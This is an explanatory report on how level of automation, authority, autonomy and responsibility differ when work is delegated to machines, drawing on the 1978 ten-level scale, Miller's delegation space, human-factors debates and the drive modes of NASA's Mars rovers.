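# Level of automation, authority, autonomy and responsibility: four separate questions about delegating to machines

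## The four questions and the words used for them

When a person hands work to a machine, four things can vary separately: how much of the work the machine does, whose decision stands, how long the machine runs before anyone checks on it, and who answers for the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have often combined all four into a single "level of automation". The best-known ranking is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. Engineers have since built similar rankings for cars, aircraft and software. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers also use the words "autonomous", "authority" and "responsible" to describe these arrangements, but often mean different things by them.

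### One trip, booked several ways

A traveller has a meeting in Los Angeles on Monday and asks an assistant at a travel agency to arrange the journey. In the simplest version, the assistant looks up flights and sends a list. The traveller picks one, buys it and bears the consequences of any mistake.

Suppose the assistant also buys the ticket, and so does more of the work. A *function* is a piece of work that a person or a machine can do, such as finding flights, choosing among them or paying. The *level of automation* is how much of a given function a machine performs. A whole trip therefore has no single level, because a program may do all of the searching, part of the choosing (by ruling out flights that land too late) and none of the paying. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the same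 errand to show how the work can grow. A boss can tell a subordinate to book a flight on a particular website, nonstop if possible, with a car and a hotel, or can just say "Get me to LAX on Monday". The shorter order hands over more, because the subordinate makes the small decisions that the longer one settled.

The work can also stay the same while the permissions change. Two assistants both find, choose and buy, but one has to send the itinerary to the traveller and wait for a yes, while the other may buy at once. They differ in *authority*, which is what a person or machine may do without asking. Miller sorts authority into seven grades:

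- **Full:** the subordinate acts and need not even report.
- **Inform:** the subordinate acts and reports, but the supervisor cannot step in.
- **Override:** the subordinate may go ahead unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** the subordinate may not go ahead until the supervisor agrees to the plan.
- **Recommend:** the subordinate proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it.
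- **Monitor:** the supervisor plans and acts, and the subordinate offers criticism.
- **None:** the supervisor has delegated nothing.

If the supervisor stays silent, the assistant buys the ticket under override but not under approval. One job can also mix grades of authority. In Miller's example of a drone that photographs a target, the automation might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority to fly it to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture. A subordinate who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit also has more freedom than one who must ask about anything over $100. Miller treats such resources as a separate dimension, but this report counts a spending limit as part of authority because it determines what the assistant may do without asking.

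An *override* is an action by which one party stops or replaces what the other is doing, as when the traveller cancels a flight the assistant has just booked. *Final authority* belongs to the party whose decision stands when the two disagree. A party can override the other without having final authority. If the assistant cancels the traveller's flight but the traveller can simply book it again, the assistant has overridden the traveller, who still has final authority. Different parties can also have final authority over different functions. If company policy lets the assistant refuse business-class fares whatever the traveller wants, the assistant has final authority over the fare, though the traveller may still have it over the dates.

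*Autonomy* here means how long, and through how many steps, a system works without human input. Suppose one assistant works for an hour, sends the itinerary and stops. Another watches fares for a month, drops an option when the airline changes its timetable, looks for a replacement, and gets in touch only when there is something to buy. The second assistant has more autonomy, but may have less authority if it must ask before every purchase and the first holds the company card. Authority and autonomy do affect each other, since an assistant that has to ask for approval each morning cannot work unattended for a month. Miller's scheme has no separate category for running time and includes it only as one of the resources a subordinate may use.

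Finally, suppose the assistant buys a ticket for Tuesday and the traveller needs a new one. The traveller, the agency or the assistant may have to pay for it. The work, the permissions and the hours don't determine who pays. A contract could move the cost from one to another without changing any step of the booking.

### Three kinds of responsibility

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, reprinted in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was the captain's job. The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that the drinking caused it. The captain was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered the captain responsible for those actions, which is a judgement about the captain's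 state of mind.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list and distinguish four senses of responsibility: role, causal, legal and moral. Three of them matter for the trip. *Assigned responsibility*, which corresponds to their role-responsibility, is the duty, fixed beforehand, to see that something goes right and to answer for it. *Causal responsibility* is how much a person's or machine's own contribution determined the outcome. *Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, as a statute, contract or court fixes it. The fourth sense, moral responsibility, concerns who deserves blame.

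The three kinds of responsibility for one wrong ticket can fall on three different parties. Suppose a traveller types the wrong date into the request, and the assistant, whose job is to check dates against the traveller's calendar, fails to do so. The agency's contract promises a refund for any ticket that does not match the calendar. The assistant had the assigned responsibility, the traveller's mistake was much of the cause, and the agency is liable.

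How much each of them caused is harder to determine. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a yes-or-no matter. An actor has it if it was a cause, even if it was not the main one. Under the test they suggest, an actor qualifies if its contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The traveller and the assistant both meet this test, but it does not rank their contributions.

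*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) aims to measure causal responsibility. It describes an earlier measure, the counterfactual pivotality model, which scores an actor's causal responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would make the actor's own choice decisive. Suppose the agency buys a ticket whenever at least one of two managers signs, and both sign. Neither signature was decisive, but either would have been if the other manager had refused, so N is 1 and each manager scores 1/2. If only one had signed, N would be 0 and that manager would score 1. Douer and Meyer find this measure of limited use for machines because it applies to a known set of past actions, while a designer needs to know how much a person will affect outcomes on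 average across many uncertain future cases. Their own model uses information theory to estimate that average effect, and it also treats causal responsibility as a matter of degree.

They also explain how someone can have a duty but little influence on the result. The person may lack the authority to do what the duty requires, or may have the authority but find the system too opaque or too complex to control. The person may also be free to overrule the machine at any time and still barely change the odds, because the result depends mostly on chance and the properties of the machine. Douer and Meyer note that the law may hold the person fully responsible in each case.

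An *authority–responsibility mismatch* occurs when one party carries out a task and another answers for its outcome. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, studied how pilots and air traffic controllers might share work. They point out that the party who answers for the task has extra work, which a plan listing only who does what leaves out. That party has to gather information about the task, watch it and perhaps step in. For example, a travel agency that refunds wrong tickets will want somebody to check the tickets its assistants buy.

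Researchers disagree about how much responsibility, if any, can pass to an assistant that is a program. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. In their view, the people and institutions around the program keep the duty to answer for the result. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. Amy Pritchett, one of the researchers on the air traffic study, told a conference that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She was describing US rules, which make the pilot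 in command legally responsible however much automation is running. Part of the disagreement is about who receives the work, since a company can take on another company's duty by contract but a program cannot enter into a contract.

### Ability

*Ability* is what a person or machine can in fact do well enough in the situation at hand. It can't be inferred from the answers to the other questions. An assistant who has bought a thousand tickets without a mistake may not have permission to buy the next one, while a beginner may hold the company card. A program may run for a month and perform badly throughout.

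The words "in the situation at hand" matter because a person's ability to act can change while their permissions stay the same. A traveller may have the right to cancel any booking within an hour but spend that hour on a plane without an internet connection. Miller raises the same worry about the override grade of authority: the supervisor may be unable to step in soon enough, or stepping in may make the system unstable. Porter and colleagues hold that an assignment is fair only if the person can do what the role demands. They call it unrealistic, for example, to expect the human in a self-driving car to take over instantly.

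### Why the words run together

"Autonomous" causes the most trouble. According to *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, researchers in robotics and AI long used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently. People then stretched it to cover everything such a system does, until it meant much the same as "automated". *J3016* avoids the word, partly because it hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from elsewhere, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. Another reason is that in law autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced automated car obeys its user's commands.

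The older double meaning is still in use. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led paper on electric aircraft, defines autonomy as both the freedom to act and decide independently and the ability to scan the environment, analyse it, decide and learn, although a machine could have either without the other.

Elsewhere, "autonomy" is mostly about permission. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agents with "full autonomy" can pursue any number of smaller goals without explicit checks and permissions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its behaviour. Under that definition, an agent may run by itself without being autonomous, and an owner's power to switch it off does not by itself count as retained authority. A program that books travel unattended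 for a month, under a mandate the traveller can withdraw, is therefore not autonomous by that definition but highly autonomous by the one used here. Even Miller, who carefully separates the dimensions, calls a subordinate "more autonomous" for needing fewer instructions, needing no approval or having a bigger budget.

A few recent writers distinguish the senses. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, warns against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy. In this report, "autonomy" always means working unattended, one of the two senses that the Mars rovers help distinguish. "Ability" means what a machine can do, and "authority" means what it is permitted to do.

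"Authority" also has two meanings. Ijtsma and colleagues define it as the requirement for someone to execute a task. In that sense, a pilot has authority over speed if setting the speed is the pilot's job, even if a controller can order a different one. In ordinary speech, authority is closer to having the final say, which would put it with the controller. In this report's terms, the pilot *carries out* the task and the controller has *final authority*. "Control" is also ambiguous. *J3016* discourages its casual use, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority, when it may only mean that the machine is steering.

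People unfamiliar with these terms can still distinguish some of the four questions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI in daily life and at work, made distinct judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should make the consequential decisions. These judgements did not cover who answers for a mistake.

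### Supervisory control and AI agents

Much of the older research concerns *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer acts. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to the way a manager gives general directions to human staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns for the next round. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. A far more complex case is a nuclear power plant, where the safety system reacts to extreme faults automatically, while people take the follow-up steps and handle the less threatening failures themselves.

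An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, over many steps, toward a goal a person sets. For example, a travel-booking agent might search for flights, compare them, fill in the airline's form, pay, and start again if the timetable changes. A chatbot that only suggests flights is not an agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, describe agents as systems that plan, maintain state (keep track of where they are in a job) and act in external environments. They want developers to write down, before building an agent, what people may delegate to it, with what tiers of authority and oversight, and how control returns to a person. They find that developers currently bury these decisions in prompts, in the technical descriptions of the agent's tools and in the rules that apply while it runs. A travel-booking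 agent's spending limit, for instance, may exist only as a line in its instructions.

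## The ten-level scale of 1978 and what it mixes together

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of a remote operator's work. The report's scale lists ten ways a person and a computer might share a decision.

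Most later writers know the list from the shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The second column of the table paraphrases that version, and the other columns show what each row implies about the human and the computer. A dash means that the question does not arise because the human acts. Rows 2 to 4 do not specify who carries out the choice. The table assigns that to the human because execution by the computer first appears in row 5.

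| Row | What the computer does | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Can the human stop it beforehand? | What the human learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human | Human | Human | – | – |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Computer | Human | Human | – | Every option |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Computer | Human, from a shortlist | Human | – | A few options |
| 4 | Suggests one | Computer | Human, who may ignore the suggestion | Human | – | One option |
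| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Computer | Computer, if the human agrees | Computer | Yes, by not approving | The plan |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in a limited time | Computer | Computer | Computer | Yes, until time runs out | The plan |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always reports | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | The result |
| 8 | Reports only if asked | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | The result, on request |
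| 9 | Reports only if it decides to | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | The result, if the computer chooses |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | Nothing |

Suppose an underwater arm has to lift a lost instrument from the seabed, and the decision is how to grip it. On row 1 the operator works out a grip and moves the arm. On row 2 the computer proposes grips by listing every one that would work. By row 4 it shows only one grip and has taken over much of the choosing as well, since an operator is unlikely to use a grip that never appears on the screen. The operator's permissions have not changed, though, and still include ignoring the computer's suggestions.

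Row 5 changes two things at once. The computer now moves the arm, and the operator only says yes or no. On row 6 the computer counts down and then lifts, so silence, which meant "no" on row 5, now means "yes". On row 7 the operator hears about the lift only after it is over. From row 7 on, the rows differ only in whether the computer must report the lift, must answer a question about it, may mention it, or does none of these.

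From row 5 to row 10 the machine does the same work, picking a grip and lifting. If the level of automation is how much of a function the machine performs, those six rows are one level. They differ first in the consent the machine needs from the human (rows 5 to 7) and then in whether it tells the human what it did (rows 7 to 10), so the upper part of the scale ranks authority. Miller interprets the scale in much the same way, as a description of how human and automation relate to each other, with little about what each does.

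The operator's work does change across the upper rows. Watching a countdown is a different job from approving a plan, and on row 8 the operator has to remember to ask what the computer has done. But these changes follow from the designer's decision to give the computer more freedom to act.

Final authority seems to pass from the human to the machine between rows 6 and 7, where the chance to veto disappears. This is uncertain because the scale covers only events up to the action and the report on it. If the operator can put the instrument down and pick it up another way, the operator keeps final authority even on row 7. And if the countdown on row 6 lasts half a second, the operator has the right to veto but too little time to use it.

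### What no row records

The scale does not record which function is automated. A bilge pump that starts when water reaches a float switch, without notifying anyone, is at level 10. A program that plans a six-week survey of the seabed, chooses the route and the instruments, and then waits for the captain's approval is at level 5. The pump ranks higher because nobody has to approve its action, although it does far less.

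The scale also leaves out running time. A computer that holds a vehicle's depth for ten seconds and one that patrols a pipeline for a month could both be on row 6. It leaves out resources as well, so a program in charge of one arm and a program in charge of a fleet may follow the same rules of consent. No row specifies who is responsible for a dropped instrument.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich pointed out in 2017 that the 1978 original listed the human's functions and the computer's functions in separate columns beside each level, so a reader could see how the work was divided. Writers who copied only the one-line descriptions lost that information and kept only the ranking of ten levels. Even the fuller table covered a single decision, so it could not show how long the machine ran or who was responsible for it.

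Some arrangements fit no row of the short form. Researchers at the MIT laboratory behind the report were building an arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position, recorded a half turn, and told the arm to pull back and check the force. Strong resistance meant that the nut was still on the thread and the arm should turn it again. The computer could then run the routine by itself, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Row 1 does not fit this arrangement because the computer helps, and rows 2 to 10 do not fit because the human chose the method and the computer proposes nothing.

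The nut remover also counts against a common inference from the scale, that every gain in automation reduces the human's control. The operator handed over all of the repetitive work and could still stop it. Every veto on the scale belongs to the human, so there is no row for a machine that leaves the work to a person but blocks some of the person's actions, like the travel assistant that refuses business-class fares.

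### Miller's delegation space

Parasuraman and colleagues had already rated automation separately for four stages of work (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so a system could be high on one and low on another. A sonar system might gather data with no human involvement and leave every decision about the data to its operator. Miller accepted this as progress but saw two limits. The four stages are very coarse groupings of tasks, and the levels within each stage still rank authority, as the old scale did. Miller would say that the automation decides how to point and configure the sensors and reports those decisions to the operator, rather than calling the system's information acquisition "high".

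Miller's own proposal has three dimensions. The *level of abstraction* is how broad a task the supervisor hands over. The *level of aggregation* is how many resources the subordinate may use, and of what kind. The *level of authority* is how freely the subordinate may decide, and it applies separately to the task and to the resources. Describing one act of delegation therefore means specifying four things: the task, the authority over it, the resources, and the authority over them. Miller calls the range of possible combinations a "delegation space".

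Miller's worked example is a drone mission called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft passes close enough to a target to photograph it. Its smaller tasks include getting an aircraft into the air, flying to the target, taking the picture, and a closing step called "Destage". Some of these break down further, so that flying to the target becomes a series of flights between waypoints. A task may also have more than one method. For example, the software could launch an aircraft or requisition one that is already flying. Operators give orders through Playbook, an interface modelled on the named plays of a sports team. They can order the whole mission with one command and leave the rest to the planning software, or order each waypoint in turn. The broader command hands over more decisions, much like the instruction "Get me to LAX on Monday".

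Until then, Playbook had used one fixed kind of authority, in which the software made a plan within the operator's limits and submitted it for approval. Miller wanted each task to have its own grade, chosen from seven that run from full to none. The drone mission uses four of them: approval for the launch, full for the flight, recommend for the picture, and inform for the closing step, which the software reports on without waiting for permission. Seven grades and four tasks allow 7 × 7 × 7 × 7, or 2,401, ways to distribute authority over this one mission, even before considering resources, and a single number from one to ten cannot distinguish them all.

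Authority can also vary by resource. A unit's software might use its own company's drone with full authority but have to ask before using one that belongs to the battalion. Miller also proposes default grades of authority. Standing rules of engagement may require a human to approve every weapon release, so for that task the software can never have more than approval authority, whatever it may do elsewhere in the mission. Sometimes the equipment determines the grade. If nobody can inspect individual flight-control commands as the aircraft issues them, the software must have either full authority over them or authority with a duty to report afterwards. The designer grants that authority because a person could not intervene in time, not because the software has been judged to deserve it.

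Most of Miller's grades have a counterpart on the 1978 scale. Row 1 corresponds to "none", rows 2 to 4 to "recommend", row 5 to "approval", row 6 to "override" and row 7 to "inform". Rows 8 to 10 come close to "full authority", although on row 8 the computer still has to answer questions. No row matches the "monitor" grade, under which the human plans and the software criticises the plan. Miller also defines the grades for a "supervisor" and a "subordinate" without fixing which is the human, so the scheme can describe a machine that supervises a person, which the 1978 scale cannot.

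This is a large improvement, but it keeps two of the old problems. Miller still calls the combination a "level of automation", and says that it rises when the task becomes broader, the resources grow or the authority increases. Suppose one system runs an entire drone mission but needs approval for every step, and another flies to a single waypoint with full authority. The first ranks higher on abstraction and the second on authority. Miller gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so the scheme can rank two systems only when one of them is at least as high on every dimension. The closing summary also defines the level of automation as the degree to which the supervisor has delegated authority, which brings back the mixture that the three dimensions had separated.

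The other problem is that Miller never defines "responsibility". Miller defines delegation as giving a subordinate "the responsibility to perform a task", together with some authority and some resources, and adds that responsibility for a broad task includes responsibility for the smaller tasks beneath it. The word probably means only that the subordinate has the job, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean that the drone's software is accountable for the mission, which Porter and colleagues, for example, would reject. If the drone photographs the wrong building, Miller's four entries show who chose the route and who approved the launch, but not who is accountable for the error.

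### The same mixture in later writing

Some later definitions of the scale use the word "responsibility". A 2024 journal commentary on automation failures describes the degree of automation as the automation's "level of responsibility" across the four stages, and cites the 1978 report for the idea of levels. Other human-factors researchers have defined the range from low to high partly by how much "autonomy and responsibility" the automation has. None of the ten rows mentions responsibility. A company could move its machine from row 7 to row 10 just by switching off the reports. If the rows measured responsibility, that change would, oddly, make the machine more responsible and the company's staff less so.

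Recent design work also mixes these terms. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adapts an eight-level NASA framework for fleets of uncrewed naval boats. It describes such frameworks first as accounts of how people and machines divide authority, then as views of how they divide responsibility, and later as measures of how much automation is present. It notes that published frameworks differ, with some ranking the system's decision authority and others the allocation of tasks. But its own framework gives each level a single picture, in which the relative size of a human icon and a machine icon shows the balance of authority, and the paper presents the same pictures as a way to clarify responsibility.

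Their fourth level shows how a label can hide a change in authority. They call it "Task delegation" and class the human as "in the loop", meaning actively engaged at every step. The software proposes tasks and the human picks one, but if the human picks nothing within a set time, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. At the next level up, the human has a limited time to veto, and van Tuijn and colleagues class the human as "on the loop", a monitor who can intervene. At both levels the software acts if the human does nothing. Later the paper uses the name "human-approved execution" for a mode for safety-critical actions that runs after explicit approval or after the veto time expires. An action would therefore count as approved even if the officer was busy with another boat and never saw the proposal. In Miller's terms this is override authority, though the paper calls it approval.

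The paper's small evaluation, however, supports separating functions. Two naval experts tried interfaces built around a middle level and a higher one in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent, and neither level was clearly better throughout. The researchers then designed a mixed version and tested it with two more experts. In this version, the software gathers and interprets data largely by itself, proposes ranked actions for a human to judge, and may carry out minor manoeuvres such as keeping the boats apart. Four people are too few to settle how a navy should run its boats, but the experts preferred different arrangements for different steps, which a single number for the whole boat would have hidden.

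### The 2018 debate

In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, human-factors researchers debated whether to keep levels of automation at all. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop such scales, wrote the opening article. The trade publication EE World reported that one criticism Kaber listed was that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". He still wanted to refine the levels and keep using them. Kaber (2019) later argued in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* that designers need descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level, from which researchers can build more detailed frameworks.

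More detail of that kind would not address the criticism about responsibility. Experiments can show that operators on row 6 miss more faults than operators on row 5, but not who should be held responsible for a missed fault, because that depends on duties that somebody assigns. To meet the criticism, a designer would have to record the assigned responsibility alongside the level.

In reply, Sheridan, whose name is on the 1978 scale, made only modest claims for levels. Sheridan argued that turning the division of work between humans and machines into a science might be impossible, and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. This defends the scale as an aid to thinking but not as a source of precise answers. Wickens (2017) went further, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simplifying and elaborating the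 idea of *degree of automation* could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A system's degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages of the work, such as deciding and acting, and as its level within each stage rises. Unlike the ten-level scale, this measure accounts for the kind of work the machine does. But it combines stage and level into one quantity, so a system that analyses a great deal under tight supervision may score much the same as one that acts freely on very little.

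In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the field consider abandoning levels. Their best evidence that levels mix separate questions comes from airlines. A working group that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2013 found that several airlines had based their policies on a simple hierarchy of automation levels. After training and flying under those policies for a while, several of the airlines concluded that they had assumed a "linear hierarchy" that did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently, and the many possible combinations have no single order from less to more automation. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation.

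Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar case from oil drilling. At a 2014 industry workshop, the speaker said that a technical group had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings, and asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful. Nobody said yes. The response of one room is weak evidence, but the airline case is stronger because the airlines had tried to work with levels before they changed course.

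They also argue that levels predict human performance badly. In a 2014 analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation generally improved routine performance and lowered workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. In one of those four, with working air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no correlation with any of the six measures. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, awareness of the situation rose with more automation. Defenders of the model later objected that such studies of experts had too little statistical power to show that an effect was absent.

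Mixing the questions together could explain part of this poor record. Two experiments might assign the same level to systems that do different work, run for different lengths of time and allow different overrides, and there would be no reason to expect people to respond to them alike. Jamieson and Skraaning blame "faulty concepts", a phrase they take from a 1963 paper on dividing work between humans and machines. But their data cannot show that the concepts are the cause, because experts also adapt to automation better than students do, and real control rooms differ from laboratories in many other ways.

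Their criticism also applies to finer schemes. They warn that replacing one hierarchy with several, for different stages or functions, may leave researchers with a description of each unique situation and no general predictions. Miller's 2,401 arrangements for one short mission illustrate the danger. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting how operators will perform, but much less of one for someone specifying what a particular machine may do. Another contributor, John Lee, thought that several perspectives might help designers more than further work on the single question of "who does what".

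### Marking functions, authority and responsibility separately

Designers can also record each answer separately and drop the overall number. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) extends HAMSTERS, a notation that describes a job as a tree of tasks. The extended notation has separate trees for the user's tasks and the software's tasks, with arrows showing where an action by one triggers an action by the other. A crown marks a task in which its owner has the right to decide. A pair of scales marks a task that sets the expected result or affects the actual one, and arrows lead from that task to the results.

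They demonstrate the notation on the Game of 15, in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. In one version the software suggests a number, and the player can accept it or ask to see another. Both sides have a task marked with the scales symbol. The player must confirm the number they want, and the software must process that number correctly. The crown appears on a different task, choosing who goes first, which belongs to the player. A designer could move the crown to the software and discuss the effect without changing who does the work.

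Before building the notation, Bouzekri and colleagues tested the ten-row scale against the same three questions. They had expected functions, authority and responsibility to pass steadily from human to computer as the rows went up, but found that they did not. By their reading, the computer has all the authority on row 7, the human regains a little on row 8 because they can ask for information, and the computer has it all again on row 9. The human also does slightly more work on row 8 than on row 7, because asking for a report is an extra step.

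In some entries they still infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. On row 5 they give the computer most of the authority because it makes the suggestion, although it may do nothing without the human's approval. On row 6 they make the human responsible after a veto and the computer responsible if there is no veto. Applied to the underwater arm, this would make an operator who objected to a bad grip responsible for what followed, but not one who had fallen asleep. If the operator's job was to watch the arm, both operators had the same duty.

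The difficulty comes partly from their definition. They call an actor responsible if it should be accountable for the result, but they use the marks to find the actor that caused an unwanted outcome. The scales symbol therefore covers both assigned and causal responsibility, and a software task can carry it even though software cannot be held accountable. The three kinds of mark also leave out running time, so a five-minute game and one that the software plays unattended all week could have identical trees.

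## Mars rovers: long periods alone, little authority

A Mars rover has to work for hours without human input because radio signals take so long to reach it. When NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres on 10 December 2025, Mars was about 362 million kilometres from Earth and a signal took about 20 minutes each way. The drive lasted two and a half hours. If an engineer had seen a problem in one of the rover's pictures and immediately sent an order to stop, the rover would have driven about 65 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order. These figures come from *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, and from *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Anthropic, whose AI model planned that day's route. In practice, JPL's engineers plan a route, send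 it and see the result later.

A Mars rover has a lot of autonomy but little authority. It runs for long periods on its own, but people on Earth choose where it goes, mark the areas it must avoid and decide how steep a slope it may climb. If ranked only by running time, which is also one way to measure AI agents, it would count as highly independent.

### Managing alone and being free to decide

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region" of a country. A machine can have either without the other. Both also depend on the situation. A household thermostat has plenty of each while it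 heats a house, but it would not work outdoors in Antarctica.

In this report's terms, self-sufficiency is close to ability and self-directedness is close to authority. Both differ from running time, since a rover can work unattended for two hours either by following a fixed list of wheel commands or by picking its own way around the rocks.

Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers had advanced autonomous capabilities, but NASA did not fully trust them and feared the high cost of a failure, so a large team of engineers "micromanaged" the vehicles. They call this *under-reliance*, in which human practice or policy prevents a machine from acting in a situation it is competent to handle. The opposite error, *over-trust*, is letting a machine operate more freely than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom is a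 burden because people have to do its work. A machine with plenty of both can still cause trouble if the people around it can't see what it is doing or predict what it will do next. Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase ability and freedom together, and to make the machine understandable as they do so.

Under-reliance on a Mars rover wastes staff time and reduces the distance driven, while over-trust can lose the vehicle, because nobody can go and pull it out. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. Because over-trust can do so much more harm, a team might reasonably restrict even a capable rover. To know whether it has restricted the rover too much, the team has to find out what the rover could have done, either through tests on Earth or by letting it try.

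The early rovers' driving record fits the essay's description but does not establish why they drove themselves so little. Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, used their onboard navigation system for only about 5% of their distance, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Distrust may explain part of that. But according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, the rovers could drive at most half a metre before halting to work out their next moves, so a team that wanted to cover ground had a good reason to send a fixed path instead. The 5% therefore reflects limited ability as well as limited permission. The halts made the rovers slower but no less autonomous, because they were waiting for their own computers and not for people.

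### What Perseverance may do by itself

Perseverance landed in 2021 with much faster image processing, so it can plan its path while it drives. Its navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead and weighs possible routes against the terrain under each wheel. The rover must also stay inside "keep-in" areas and outside "keep-out" areas that people have marked, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

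How much the rover may do about an obstacle depends on the drive mode. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, a report by the JPL team that operates the rover, list four modes and the distance driven in each up to 11 December 2025:

| Drive mode | What the rover may do | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follow the path sent from Earth, ignoring its own hazard map | 23% |
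| Guarded | Follow the path, but stop if an obstacle blocks it | 0.6% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Steer around areas that people have marked | 0% |
| Avoid all | Steer around marked areas and any hazards it detects | 75% |

In every mode, the rover drives the whole way without human input. Its unguarded and "avoid all" modes therefore have the same autonomy, but they differ in authority. The rover has spent about 120 hours driving unguarded, with almost no freedom to choose its path, and about 344 hours in "avoid all" mode, free to pick its own way between the points the team has set.

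In guarded mode, the rover can override its engineers in a small way by stopping on a path they ordered. The engineers still have final authority, because they can examine the pictures and send a new plan, including one that tells the rover to ignore its hazard map.

JPL often says that Perseverance has done more than 90% of its driving autonomously, a higher figure than 75%. In its October 2026 account of the distance record, JPL says more carefully that the rover used its navigation system "to evaluate the terrain" over more than 90% of its distance. The higher figure appears to include stretches where the software mapped the ground but was not allowed to leave the path. The "autonomous" share therefore depends on whether one counts all the distance over which the rover assessed the ground or only the distance over which it could act on its assessment.

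The team can also change the rover's permissions without changing its hardware. JPL first set the navigation software to refuse any slope steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test vehicle in pure sand. That limit was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor for three years. Then, for two months in 2024, the rover could not use the software because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. Engineers ran simulations, concluded that a higher limit would not harm overall performance, and raised it. They also rewrote parts of the software. Raising the limit corrected under-reliance on the software, while the new code added abilities it had lacked.

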